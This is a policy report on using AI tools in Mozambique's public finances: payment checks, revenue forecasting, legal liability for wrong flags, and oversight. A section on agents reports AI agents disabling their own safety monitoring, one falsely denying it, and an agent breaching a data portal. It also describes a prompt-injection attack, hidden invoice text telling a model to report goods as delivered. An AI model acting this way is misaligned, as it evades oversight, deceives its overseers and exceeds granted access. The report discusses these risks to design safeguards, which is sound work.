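### What carries over to Mozambique

Two newer results from tax and customs are more encouraging than the Senegalese audits. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, estimates that replacing the least promising 10 per cent of audits in Italy with cases chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 per cent. The estimate is calculated from past audits, so it does not test whether inspectors would put off the algorithm's cases.

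IGC reports that inspectors in Paraguay found fraud in 18 per cent of the shipments they inspected under the usual system. With an algorithm, the rate was 73 per cent, with about 70 per cent fewer full inspections. If these figures hold, inspectors using the algorithm would find 219 frauds in 300 inspections, compared with 180 in 1,000 under the usual system. IGC's *Countering customs fraud and corruption with machine learning* describes a randomised trial that was due to run until September 2026, but it is unclear whether the 73 per cent comes from that trial or from a test on old data.

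The most useful lesson for Mozambique is to start by checking for discrepancies between two independent records. The Senegalese formula performed best with third-party data, and much of what Alice does is look up suppliers in other databases. Comparing a delivery note with an invoice, or a supplier's tax declaration with the state's payments to it, is a better starting point than a general risk score.

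Screening tenders before the state signs a contract also looks promising. The government's planned purchasing platform would supply the notices in electronic form, and the Administrative Court already examines many contracts in advance. Alice works in Portuguese, but its tests reflect Brazilian law, so Mozambique would have to write its own. Dantas and Martins partly attribute Alice's false alarms to the separate procurement law for state companies. Mozambique would also face two obstacles that TCU auditors described to a South African delegation: the same item goes by many names, and getting access to other bodies' databases took negotiation.

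The savings and precision rates from other countries do not apply to Mozambique. Brazil, for example, had electronic notices and about 1,157 audit staff at CGU alone. The Indian and Senegalese results suggest that Mozambique should give named inspectors time to follow up flags before it spends much on producing more.

### Forecasting revenue

The state collected 183.3 billion meticais in the first half of 2026, 45.03 per cent of the annual forecast, according to a government budget report that Lusa obtained in August. The simplest full-year forecast doubles that figure to 366.6 billion meticais, about 40 billion short of the 407 billion forecast in the budget.

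Doubling first-half revenue to estimate the year's total assumes that the two halves are equal. In 2025 the state collected 171.8 billion meticais in the first half and 352.7 billion in the whole year, according to figures in *BdPESOE 2025*, a brief for the watchdog CIP (Boene 2026). The first half brought in 48.7 per cent of the total. If 2026 follows the same seasonal pattern, revenue for the year will be about 376.3 billion.

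A third rule applies last year's collection rate to the new budget, without using half-year figures. Boene's tables show that the state collected 91.8 per cent of budgeted revenue in 2023, 91.6 per cent in 2024 and 91.4 per cent in 2025. These figures are less favourable than Orre's view that revenue forecasts have been generally realistic. Anyone could have applied the rule to the 2026 budget on the day parliament passed it.

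| Rule | Revenue in 2026, billion meticais | Below the budget by |
|---|---|---|
| Double the first half | 366.6 | 40.4 |
| Use the seasonal pattern of 2025 | 376.3 | 30.7 |
| Apply last year's collection rate to the budget | 372.0 | 35.0 |

The first two rules differ by 9.7 billion meticais, or about $150 million, which is more than the 6 billion a year that the government planned to pay small suppliers.

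The ministry should test the rules on earlier years before choosing between them. For 2025, doubling gives 343.6 billion, 9.1 billion too low, while the collection-rate rule gives 353.4 billion, 0.7 billion too high. The collection-rate rule was also off by 0.8 billion in 2024, but it was 19.3 billion too high in 2023 because the rate had been 97.2 per cent the year before.

The seasonal rule fits 2025 perfectly only because the 48.7 per cent comes from that year. A fair test would forecast 2025 from the pattern of 2024 and earlier years. Relying on one year is also risky, especially 2025, because unrest after the election disrupted the first months and may have pushed some revenue into the second half. In that case, the forecast of 376.3 billion is too high. An average over several years would be safer, and CEDSIF should have the figures to calculate it.

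An AI model can have the same fault on a larger scale. With enough adjustable settings, it can reproduce every past year exactly and still forecast the next one badly. CEDSIF should therefore choose a past year, build the model only from the years before it, forecast that year and measure the error, then repeat this for other years. The model should use only the figures that the treasury had at the time. For example, the report on the first half of 2026 reached Lusa on 24 August, nearly eight weeks after the half-year ended, though the treasury can see its own bank receipts much sooner.

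The model then has to beat whichever simple rule did best on the same hidden years. Suppose the model misses by six billion meticais on average, the doubling rule by nine billion and the seasonal rule by five billion. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the model cuts the doubling rule's error by a third, but the treasury would do better with the seasonal rule, which is free and easy for anyone to check with a calculator.

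Later figures suggest that all three forecasts for 2026 may be too low. By the end of September, revenue was 10.3 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Executive Digest's *Receitas do Estado moçambicano aumentaram 10,3% até setembro e despesas caíram 7%* (2026). If that growth held for the whole year, revenue would be about 389 billion meticais, still 18 billion below the budget. Growth was only 6.7 per cent in the first half, so the third quarter was much stronger, possibly in part because of a one-off payment. The final 2026 figure will be a good test of any model that CEDSIF builds before that figure is known.

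### From revenue to weekly cash

The treasury needs to know more than the annual total, because it can run out of money in one week of an otherwise good year. Suppose it starts a fortnight with 12 billion meticais. In the first week it collects eight billion and pays suppliers three billion, which leaves 17 billion. In the second week it collects six billion, then pays 17.5 billion in salaries and four billion in debt service, and has 1.5 billion left. If revenue is 15 per cent lower than expected in both weeks, it is 2.1 billion short of the forecast and cannot make all the payments. (These figures are invented.)

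A forecast should therefore give a range as well as a single number. If the range is supposed to contain the actual figure nine times out of ten, the treasury can count how often it did. The treasury should also count overestimates and underestimates separately, because suppliers wait for their money when the forecast is too high, and the state may borrow without needing to when it is too low.

Spending is harder to forecast than revenue. Lusa reported that the state spent 188.25 billion meticais in the first half of 2026, 36.16 per cent of the annual limit and 11.8 per cent less than a year earlier. By September the fall had narrowed to 7 per cent. The government described the first-half result as "relatively prudent" in its report, but a state that owes suppliers tens of billions of meticais may also spend less because it has run out of cash. The forecast therefore needs to include unpaid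 bills and commitments as well as past payments.

Foreign grants and loans are another weak point. In 2025 the government expected 88.2 billion meticais from them and received 30.3 billion, according to Boene's tables. The 57.9 billion shortfall was much larger than the 33.2 billion shortfall in revenue, though much of the foreign money was for projects, which shrank along with it. The government had planned to borrow 35.1 billion at home and borrowed 62.5 billion, more than 90 per cent of it through short-term treasury bills and loans from the central bank. A better tax model would not have prevented the shortfall in foreign money. The treasury could make more progress by asking donors each month what they will pay and when, and by recording how often they pay as promised.

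### Running a tool alongside existing practice

The ministry should test a tool for several months before letting it affect any payment. During the test, the tool scores each payment, but the officials who approve payments do not see the score. CEDSIF can then compare the tool's flags with what inspectors find, and an error in the tool does not leave a school without desks or a supplier unpaid. If an inspector confirms a fraud during this period, the ministry should still act on it.

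To test whether the tool is better than the inspectors, the ministry could split 1,000 checks between 400 payments flagged by the tool, 400 chosen by inspectors in their usual way and 200 drawn at random. Checking only the flagged payments would not allow this comparison. Someone outside the team should mix the cases and remove any sign of how they were chosen. This would help avoid the problem in Senegal, where inspectors knew which cases were not their own. Inspectors may still recognise the cases they picked, so a different team should carry out the checks if there are enough people.

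With 400 checks in each group, the ministry could be fairly confident about a large difference, such as 50 per cent of payments being irregular in one group and 40 per cent in the other. A difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. The random group would give only a rough estimate of how common irregularities are. If two of its 200 payments were irregular, the true rate could be from about 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

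Inspectors should also record the hours they spend, the sums involved and the checks they don't finish. Without these records, a tool whose cases go unresolved could look as good as one whose cases lead to repayments.

A cash forecast is easier to test than a tool for finding irregular payments. Each Monday, a treasury official writes down a forecast for the coming weeks before seeing the tool's, and CEDSIF saves both, along with a forecast from the best simple rule. After six months there are 26 results to compare. A full year would be better, because tax deadlines, the 13th month salary and the rush to spend before the budget closes do not all fall in the same half of the year.

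If a payment tool passes the silent test, the ministry could introduce it in some districts before others and choose the first ones at random. Mozambique has 154 districts, and the ministry could start with about 40 of those that use e-SISTAFE and compare them with the rest. IGC also recommends introducing tools in phases, choosing at random where possible, and advises tax authorities to track delays and the risk of corruption as well as revenue.

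At first, the tool should hold only payments with a clear discrepancy, such as an invoice that the state has already paid. The hold should expire after a few days unless an official confirms it, and the supplier should be able to contest it. In the payment example, even the strict setting would stop 495 legitimate payments, and suppliers in Mozambique already wait months for their money. When the signal is weaker, inspectors can check the payment after the state has made it. The money may then be harder to recover, but a false alarm would harm the supplier much less.

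Before the trial, the ministry should write down what results would make it drop the tool, because the officials who bought it will later have reasons to call almost any result a success. The ministry could decide, for instance, to drop the tool if fewer than one in five flagged payments turns out to be irregular, or if the tool finds less money per hour of work than inspectors do on their own.

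## Deciding who is responsible when an AI tool is wrong

Móveis Lúrio, an invented furniture company, has delivered 500 desks to a district education office and is waiting to be paid two million meticais. Its invoice has the same number, 117, and the same amount as one the state has already paid to another supplier, so an AI tool that ignores tax numbers flags it as a duplicate. The company has done nothing wrong, but when it gets paid now depends on what officials do about the flag.

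### Holding the payment and giving reasons

Three officials can stop the payment: the one who verifies the invoice, the one who approves the payment order, and the one who releases the cash at the treasury. The tool has no legal power of its own. Assembleia da República's *Lei n.º 7/2014* (2014), the law on cases in the administrative courts, voids any decision made by someone without the power to make it. If CEDSIF programmed e-SISTAFE to block flagged payments automatically, Móveis Lúrio could argue that no authorised official had decided to hold its money. The ministry can avoid this dispute by having a named official confirm each hold within a day or two.

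The official also has to explain the hold, because Law 7/2014 requires the notice of a decision to include its grounds. "The system flagged your invoice" is hardly a ground, since the company cannot answer it. "The state paid invoice 117 for the same amount on 3 March" is much better, because Móveis Lúrio can reply the same day with its tax number and the signed delivery note. The company cannot answer a score of 0.83 either, so the ministry should not hold a payment on a score alone.

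If the notice leaves out the reasons, the company has 30 days to ask for them, and the deadline for going to court stops running while it waits. The law is less clear about what happens to a decision without reasons. One article makes it void, which would let the company challenge it at any time. Another lists missing reasons as a defect of form, which the company must challenge within 90 days. Keeping to the 90 days would be safer.

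### Appealing, and paying for the delay

Móveis Lúrio would normally start by complaining to the office that held the payment, or to the official's superior. The Assembleia da República's *Lei do Procedimento Administrativo* (2011) governs this stage. A good complaints desk could settle the case in an hour, because the two invoices have different tax numbers.

Going to court is harder because Law 7/2014 allows appeals only against final, enforceable decisions. A flag is not one, and the ministry could argue that a temporary hold isn't either. Mozambican lawyers have questioned this limit, and *Estudos sobre Contencioso Administrativo e Constitucional Moçambicano* (Gomes, Amade and colleagues, 2017) includes a chapter on whether it is constitutional. If the office does not answer by the deadline, the company can treat the silence as a refusal and then has 365 days to appeal.

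A case against a district office would probably start in a provincial administrative court, where the company does not need a lawyer. The ministry has 20 days to respond, the public prosecutor has eight days and later another ten, and the judges have 15 days to rule once they have the file. That makes 53 days even if the court hears no witnesses, and taking evidence can add as many as 45 more. The appeal does not suspend the hold, but the company can separately request a suspension, which the court must treat as urgent.

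The law is poorly suited to errors that affect many suppliers at once. Companies can sue together if one written order held all their payments, but probably not if e-SISTAFE produced a separate hold for each. They may do better to challenge the rule behind the holds. Anyone harmed by a general administrative rule can ask the court at any time to declare it illegal, and a ministerial instruction to hold every flagged payment could count as such a rule.

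If Móveis Lúrio borrows two million meticais at 20 per cent a year (an invented rate) to get through a 60-day hold, it will pay about 66,000 meticais in interest, or roughly $1,000. Article 58 of the Constitution makes the state liable for damage that its agents cause through illegal acts, and Law 7/2014 lets the company claim damages in the same case as its appeal. But few companies would go to court over $1,000, and an official who holds an invoice for a few days on a plausible suspicion may have acted legally, in which case the company would probably get nothing.

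In practice, suppliers whose invoices are wrongly held bear the cost of the tool's mistakes. The ministry could change this by paying them a fixed daily rate on every such invoice, without waiting for a claim, from the budget of the unit that runs the tool. This would give the unit a reason to fix its matching rule. If an outside company provided the tool and it did not work as promised, the ministry should be able to recover the cost under the contract.

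### Mozambique's rules on AI and data

No law in force deals specifically with AI in public payments. A supplier's main protection is the general law on appeals. Most of the newer rules concern security or are still being prepared.

| Rule or body | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Law 7/2014 on administrative court cases | In force |
| Cybersecurity Law (13/2026) and Cybercrime Law (14/2026) | In force since 29 September; the cabinet has until 28 December to issue detailed regulations |
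| Personal data protection law | A proposal |
| National AI Strategy | In preparation, for 2027–2031 |
| National Commission for AI | Created in April 2026, with an advisory role |

The Cybersecurity Law applies to the public administration as well as to companies. Each organisation must appoint a cybersecurity officer and an internal cybersecurity auditor, set up a team to respond to incidents, and report serious ones, according to PLMJ's *New legal framework for cybersecurity and cybercrime*, a guide by a Portuguese law firm and its Mozambican partner. LEX Africa's *The intro of the Nat Cybersecurity System* (2026) adds that organisations must have backups and a way to recover their systems. These duties are useful for any office that runs an AI tool, but a secure tool can still flag the wrong invoice.

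The proposed data protection law would give people the right to see how an organisation uses their data, to object in some situations, and to have errors corrected. It would protect only individuals, so an employee whom a tool mistook for a ghost worker could use it, but a company such as Móveis Lúrio could not. PLMJ's November 2025 summary of the bill does not list a right to have a person review an automated decision, though parliament could still add one. In August 2026 the authorities were preparing to send the bill to parliament, Lusa reported, and in December a senior official still described it as a proposal, according to allAfrica.

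The Electronic Transactions Act already requires organisations that process personal data to appoint a data protection officer. The first round of inspections found that many had not fully met the Act's requirements, and the regulator said it would start enforcing them.

That regulator is INTIC, the National Institute of Information and Communication Technologies. EU SEE's *Public Consultation on the First Draft of Mozambique’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that INTIC held a consultation on the draft from 4 May to 4 June 2026, before sending it for government approval. The draft treats governance, cybersecurity, data systems and regulatory oversight as core components, according to News Central's *Mozambique Moves to Govern AI*. ITWeb Africa's *Mozambique unveils national AI strategy* reports that INTIC's chairman, Lourino Chemane, also wants regulatory sandboxes, where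 organisations test AI under supervision before using it widely. The silent test of a payment tool would fit well in such a sandbox.

The National Commission for AI can advise the government on AI policies and draft laws, but it does not license tools or hear complaints. According to LEX Africa's *Creation of the National Commission for Artificial Intelligence in Mozambique* (2026), the minister for information and communication technologies chairs the commission, and the ministers of defence and education are vice-presidents. Its members include the Supreme Court, public prosecutors, regulators, academics and civil society. The decree requires the commission to publish its reports and opinions every six months, so it could usefully review the finance ministry's plans in public.

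INTIC runs the commission's secretariat, acts as the national cybersecurity authority and would become the data protection authority under the bill. Combining these roles may be efficient for a country with few specialists. But INTIC would be checking its own advice if it advised the finance ministry on a tool and later had to investigate a leak from it.

The finance ministry can set its own rules without waiting for the national strategy. The central bank approved its own AI policy in 2026, with principles for safe, transparent and responsible use (Banco de Moçambique, *Artificial Intelligence Risks and Opportunities Take Centre Stage at 17th Scientific Seminar*, 2026). The education authorities are also preparing AI rules for schools and universities, which were due to reach the cabinet before the end of the year (Whitehead, *Mozambique Drafts AI Rules for Schools and Universities*, 2026).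 A short finance ministry order could state who may hold a payment and for how long, what the notice must contain, and where the supplier can complain.

### What each institution should answer for

The Ministry of Finance should be responsible for the whole tool, even if CEDSIF runs it or a company built it. The ministry decides what the tool checks and what happens after it flags something, so it should not be able to blame the software when a supplier complains. One named senior official should hold this responsibility.

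Internal inspectors should check whether officials follow the rules. Jornal Notícias' *Namashulua pede acções firmes para proteger finanças públicas* (2026) reports that the General Inspectorate of the State took over the work of the former finance and public administration inspectorates in January 2026. It is presumably now responsible for checking old supplier claims too. Its head, Carmelita Namashulua, told staff in October that they should answer every petition and complaint by its deadline. This rule would be well suited to complaints about wrong flags, and a cluster of these complaints in one province could also reveal a fault in the tool.

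The Administrative Court may have to approve the contract to buy the tool, audits the accounts afterwards, and hears appeals. These roles can conflict. Different sections of the court carry them out, which reduces the risk, but its judges and auditors should still stay out of designing the tool. Otherwise a supplier could reasonably doubt that the court would judge it fairly.

Parliament's job is to make the rules and question the minister, while individual invoices should stay with the courts. It could pass a law that limits the length of holds and makes compensation automatic, which would be harder to change than a ministry order. It could also ask the court to include the tool's errors in its annual report on the General State Account. Parliament has been weak at following up audit reports, so publishing the error figures may do more good than sending them to a committee.

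### The records an auditor would need

An auditor should be able to find out why the tool flagged Móveis Lúrio's invoice a year or two later, after CEDSIF has changed the software several times. For each flag, CEDSIF would need to save:

- the payment order, the time, and the data that the tool used;
- the version of the tool, its threshold, and the reason or score it produced;
- the official who saw the flag, what that official decided and why, and any later change to the decision.

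CEDSIF also needs records about the tool itself, including its rules or model, the data used to build it, its test results, a list of changes with the person who approved each one, and a list of everyone who can alter it. An auditor can then rerun the old version on the same invoice. A rented language model may no longer exist by the time of the audit, so CEDSIF should also keep the exact instructions it sent and the answer it received.

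The Cybersecurity Law requires organisations to keep traffic data, the technical record of communications, for at least a year. Traffic data would not include the reasons for the tool's output, and a year is too short for a financial audit. The court audits the General State Account well after the financial year ends, so it could easily be examining a January payment more than a year after it was made. The ministry should keep the logs until the court has finished with that year's accounts and any appeals are over.

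Good logs also protect the ministry. In an appeal, Law 7/2014 requires the public body to hand over its original file, and a court could well treat the AI tool's log as part of that file. If the body refuses an order to produce the file and has no good excuse, it commits an offence and must then disprove any facts that the supplier cannot prove without the file. The court can also call in technical experts, but they could do little without the logs.

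Officials could sign important records electronically, so that later changes could be detected. Mozambique's digital certification system has already handled more than 5,000 signed documents in over 40 public and private institutions, according to Portal do Governo de Moçambique's *Governo reforça aposta na transformação digital*.

### When the tool flags someone powerful

If the tool flags a company owned by a minister's brother, CEDSIF's staff could switch the tool off, raise the threshold, or add the company to a list of suppliers that the tool ignores. An official could also mark the flag as false without checking it. This would probably be the easiest option to pass off as routine work, because it doesn't change the software.

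The Ministry of Finance supervises both CEDSIF and the new State Procurement Centre, which will run central purchasing. A senior person in the ministry could therefore influence the purchase, the payment and the tool that checks both. To make interference harder, e-SISTAFE could send a copy of every flag to the Administrative Court as soon as the tool produces it, before anyone in the ministry can delete it. Any exemption for a supplier should need approval from two institutions and expire after a few months.

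The ministry still needs a quick way to override a faulty tool. If the tool suddenly flagged half of all salaries, CEDSIF should be able to lift the holds within minutes. CEDSIF could leave the tool running and save its flags, so that nobody could use an emergency to hide a particular flag.

The new Cybercrime Law could deter some tampering. PLMJ lists prison sentences of one to five years for unlawfully changing or deleting computer data to create false documents. But the law will not help much if police and prosecutors are unwilling to investigate the people who ordered the tampering. Even then, the court's copy of the flags would let auditors, and perhaps journalists, ask what happened to a case.

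### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, ran from 2015 to 2019. It used a simple rule and no machine learning. The welfare agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

The method fails for anyone with an uneven income. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. The yearly total is A$26,000, so the rule assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those without work. The person then appears to have hidden income, and the agency demands money back unless they can find old payslips to show otherwise.

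When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government cancelled the debts, refunded the money and paid a further A$112 million in the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging before the scheme began, and that officials went ahead anyway.

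### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, mostly between 2005 and 2019. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but was not told why the model had scored them so highly.

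Much of the harm then came from a strict reading of the law. A parent who could not prove a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. A parent with €10,000 in benefits and €500 in unproven costs might have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

An early estimate put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but by 2025 the state had recognised roughly 40,000. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. It promised each recognised parent at least €30,000 and cancelled many of their debts, but parents with larger losses were still waiting for full compensation years later.

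### Which failures an AI tool can cause

| | Robodebt | Dutch benefits affair |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation or model | Spread yearly income evenly over all fortnights | Used citizenship as a sign of risk |
| Law | No legal basis for debts calculated this way | Full repayment for small errors |
| Management | Went ahead despite legal doubts; made people disprove the debt | Gave reviewers no reasons; dismissed parents' complaints |

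Better software would have prevented only part of the harm in the Netherlands and Australia. Even an accurate Dutch model would have sent parents who had made small errors into a system that took away a year's benefits. The Australian rule worked as its designers intended, but raising debts that way was unlawful. In both countries, people had complained for years before the government accepted that the system itself was wrong.

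In the Móveis Lúrio case, the software fails because its matching rule ignores tax numbers. This error would cause a few days' delay if an official had to check the documents and answer the company quickly. But it could bankrupt the company if the ministry cancelled the contract because of the flag, or made the owner prove that no other company had used the number 117. The ministry should therefore decide what happens after the tool flags a company before it tries to make the tool more accurate.

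### Tools that advise and agents that act

The damage that a tool can do depends largely on its permissions in e-SISTAFE.

| Permission | With Móveis Lúrio's invoice | If the tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read and advise | Tells an official that two invoices have the same number | The official loses a few minutes, or delays a valid payment |
| Hold | Blocks the payment until an official decides | The supplier waits |
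| Change records | Marks the invoice as cancelled | A real debt disappears from the accounts |
| Release payments | Sends two million meticais to a bank account | The state may never recover the money |

The ministry should start with the first permission and, after testing, add holds for clear discrepancies. An agent could also prepare entries for an official to confirm, such as figures copied from an invoice. There is no good case yet for letting an agent change records or release payments alone. Typing a payment order takes an official a few minutes, and saving that time is not worth the risk of losing two million meticais.

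Each AI agent should have its own login, with only the access it needs. If an agent used an official's login, an auditor could not tell whether the agent or the official had entered a payment. Mozambican officials have already used one another's passwords in e-SISTAFE, and agents would make this problem worse.

Unlike ordinary software, language models can also mistake text in a document for an instruction. A dishonest supplier could add a line to an invoice in tiny white letters telling the model to report that all 500 desks had arrived. The model might then mislead the official it advises or, if it is an agent that can approve payments, approve the payment itself. Developers can reduce this risk but cannot yet rule it out, so e-SISTAFE itself should block any payment that goes beyond the agent's permissions.

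Incidents in 2026 show that agents can also exceed their permissions without an attacker's help. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. CEDSIF should therefore store the logs where an agent cannot change them and not rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

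An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Mozambique's Cybersecurity Law obliges the finance ministry to report serious incidents, but the ministry cannot report an incident that its supplier has not disclosed. The contract should require a foreign supplier to report a breach within a day or two, wherever the ministry hosts the tool.

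An attacker who gains control of an AI tool could copy salaries, bank details and tax numbers, even if the tool can only read records. CEDSIF can limit the damage by restricting the tool's access to one payment at a time and only the fields it needs. INTIC has had a platform for reporting personal data breaches since February 2026 (TechAfrica News, 2026). The Cybersecurity Law also provides for fines, but fining a ministry mostly moves public money from one state body to another. Threatening to name the responsible official would probably work better.

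### Whether human approval works

There are good reasons to require an official's approval before a flag affects a supplier. The official has the legal power to decide and can be held to account. An official can also telephone a school to ask whether its desks arrived, or notice that two apparently duplicate invoices come from different companies.

However, approval is of little use if the official just clicks "confirm". In Poland, employment offices used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Some of the unchanged results were surely right, so the figure does not measure how many errors staff missed.

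*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, they gave the right answer about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 45 per cent. Officials checking an invoice may do better, because they can compare it with a delivery note.

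Evidence is mixed on whether public officials rely too heavily on algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants showed no sign of following an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. However, the civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, so they may have been unusually wary. In Senegal, the problem was the opposite of over-reliance, as tax inspectors put off many of the cases that the formula had chosen.

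The time officials have for each check probably matters a great deal. An official who approves 200 payments in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, too little to open three documents and call a school. The ministry should send each official only as many flags as they can check properly. It should also make sure that rejecting a flag takes no more paperwork than confirming it, and that nobody suffers for an honest mistake.

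The ministry can test whether the officials' review catches wrong flags. Each month, CEDSIF could mix 20 flags it knows to be wrong, such as the one on Móveis Lúrio's invoice, into the officials' ordinary work. It could do this on a test copy of the system so that no real supplier has to wait. If officials confirm 15 of the 20, their approval gives suppliers little protection, and the ministry should suspend the holds until it has fixed the review.

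## Checking whether the plan is being carried out

An outside reader needs evidence of activity (the Ministry of Finance has bought or built an AI tool), use (officials act on what it produces) and results (the public finances change, such as through fewer wrong payments, better forecasts or lower arrears). Each needs separate evidence because the ministry could buy a tool that no official uses, or officials could use one that makes no difference to payments.

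| Tool | Activity | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking payments | The ministry signs a contract | Officials decide most flags within a few days and record why | Random checks find fewer irregular payments |
| Forecasting cash | The tool produces a forecast every week | The treasury uses it to set spending limits | The error is smaller than that of the best simple rule |
| Checking supplier claims | Staff scan the invoices | Inspectors accept or reject the claims | Honest suppliers get their money sooner |

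A worse tool often produces more flags, so the number of flags is not a result. Precision, the share of flags that prove correct, can also mislead, because officials can raise it by checking only the easiest cases.

### Dates to check against

The published summaries include no deadline for an AI tool, so most of the dates below are suggestions, counted back from 2030, when the Digital Plan ends.

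| Step | Date | Basis for the date | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full texts published | End of 2026 | Suggestion | The official gazette or the ministry's website |
| Budget line | December 2026 | Parliament passed the 2026 budget in December 2025 | A sum for AI in the 2027 budget |
| Named owner | March 2027 | Suggestion | A ministerial order that names a post |
| Tender | June 2027 | Suggestion | A public notice |
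| Trial | October 2027 to September 2028 | Suggestion | A test plan published beforehand |
| Test results | December 2028 | Suggestion | Error rates, including the bad ones |
| Wider use | From January 2029 | Suggestion | A list of the offices using the tool |
| Independent audit | December 2030 | Suggestion, to match the end of the Digital Plan | A report by the Administrative Court or its successor |

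If the first money for AI does not come until the 2028 budget, the later steps in this schedule move back a year and the audit falls in 2031, after the Digital Plan has ended. CEDSIF could write simple checks without a tender, so a missing tender notice does not prove that nothing is happening, and it is a less worrying sign than a missing owner or test plan.

Publishing the texts is the easiest step, but the government has been careless about it before. It announced its economic recovery plan in September 2025 but took three weeks to post the text on the finance and planning ministries' joint website, as an archive item with no headline. Orre found this worrying because Mozambican governments have announced many plans and soon forgotten them.

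Two deadlines unrelated to AI will give an early idea of how reliable the ministry's dates are. The finance minister told the procurement agency to have its headquarters, statute, internal rules and staffing structure ready by December 2026, allAfrica reported. The 90-day check of old supplier claims should end soon afterwards.

The Strategy may also get money from the World Bank. Early Warning System's *Mozambique Program to Strengthen Public Expenditure Results*, an entry in a database of development bank projects, lists a proposed grant of $150 million towards a five-year, $217 million programme to support the Strategy and a separate reform of the public sector. Two of the programme's three parts concern staff and pay, and the description mentions biometric attendance checks but not AI. The Bank's board was due to vote on 28 October 2026, but the entry still lists the grant as proposed.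 If the board approves it, the Bank's progress reports would give readers a source other than the ministry.

### Where Mozambique starts from

A PEFA assessment grades 31 parts of a country's finance system from A to D. The latest one on Mozambique, *Relatório de Performance GFP em Moçambique* (Drossos, Reite and Maximiano, 2021), uses data up to 2019. Orre's summary of it lists no A grades, four parts with a B or B+ and 16 with a C or C+, which leaves 11 with a D or D+. Economic forecasting was basic, while cash management, the control of late payments, competition in purchasing and external audit were below basic.

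These grades are too broad to measure the effect of a single tool. A tool could halve the number of duplicate payments without changing any grade. The grades are also about seven years old, so they cannot show conditions just before the ministry introduced AI. The ministry should ask for a new assessment in 2027 and another after 2030.

The Open Budget Survey measures how open a country's budget process is, mainly by checking which documents the government publishes and what they contain. Essinalo (2026) reports the latest scores, out of 100, in *Moçambique estagnado no ranking do Inquérito ao Orçamento Aberto (OBS) 2025*, a brief for the watchdog CIP.

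| Part of the survey | What it measures | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Whether the public can get eight main budget documents with enough detail | 47 | 48 |
| Participation | Formal opportunities for the public to take part in the budget process | 15 | 13 |
| Oversight | The role of parliament and the state auditor | 41 | 41 |

The 2025 edition describes the situation at the end of 2024. Mozambique's transparency score is above the sub-Saharan African average of 38 but far below South Africa's 82. The International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey 2023* treats 61 as the score at which a country is probably publishing enough. Essinalo writes that Mozambique gained ten points since 2015 by releasing documents, with no matching improvement in their content. For example, the audit report scored only 33.

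Mozambique publishes all of the eight documents except the mid-year review, which would update the forecasts of revenue and spending for the rest of the year. A cash forecasting tool would produce much of the material for this review, so publishing the review would be a good public sign that the treasury was using the tool. It would also raise the transparency score, even if suppliers waited just as long for their money.

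New editions have come out every two years. If the 2027 edition follows the same pattern, it will describe the end of 2026 and make a better baseline.

The Administrative Court, which audits the legality of public spending, reports findings instead of scores. It could not trace $9 million in gas revenue, and readers can easily check whether a later General State Account explains the money. The court's figure for the irregular spending it prevents is harder to use, because it more than tripled in 2026, before the ministry had introduced any AI tool. Another rise in 2029 would therefore not show that a tool was working.

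### What happened to earlier reform plans

The government adopted its first national finance management strategy in about 2014 or 2015, according to the IMF's timeline. A target-by-target review of that strategy is hard to find. The closest substitute is a comparison of PEFA results from 2015 and 2019, which covers the strategy's early years. Orre reports that half of the areas got worse and only a few improved. The strategy clearly did not produce a general improvement, but it may have prevented an even larger decline, because the hidden debts scandal broke in 2016 and donors cut their support.

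Some parts of the plan happened, such as the work that led to the national directorate for fiscal risks. The 2018 plan to make offices record purchases on time went much worse and is still unfinished.

The World Bank's evaluation *The World Bank Group in Mozambique, Fiscal Years 2008–21* found similarly mixed results. Projects the Bank supported tangibly improved municipal revenue collection, and the Bank helped set up rules for managing gas and mining. But its work on a fiscal rule and a sovereign wealth fund had no tangible outcome in those years. Parliament passed the law on the fund only in late 2023.

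Politics was one cause of delay. From 2007 to 2009, a scheme known as the "7 million" sent large sums to the districts and let local officials of the ruling party distribute them to their supporters. Orre describes this as neglect or outright sabotage of donors' 15 years of work to tie local spending to local planning. In *The Saga and Limits of Public Financial Management*, Cruz, Ferreira and colleagues also conclude that the main obstacle is political. They want the ruling party to recognise how much the country depends on a good finance system of its own.

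The World Bank's evaluation gives more hope that stalled reforms can be revived. After the hidden debts came to light, the government became more willing to control corruption, and work on state-owned companies and debt made tangible progress. Reforms in provinces and districts ran into serious difficulties, many of which the World Bank solved by paying the government for results instead of inputs. The Bank was judging its own work, though its evaluators also called its support for decentralisation ineffective.

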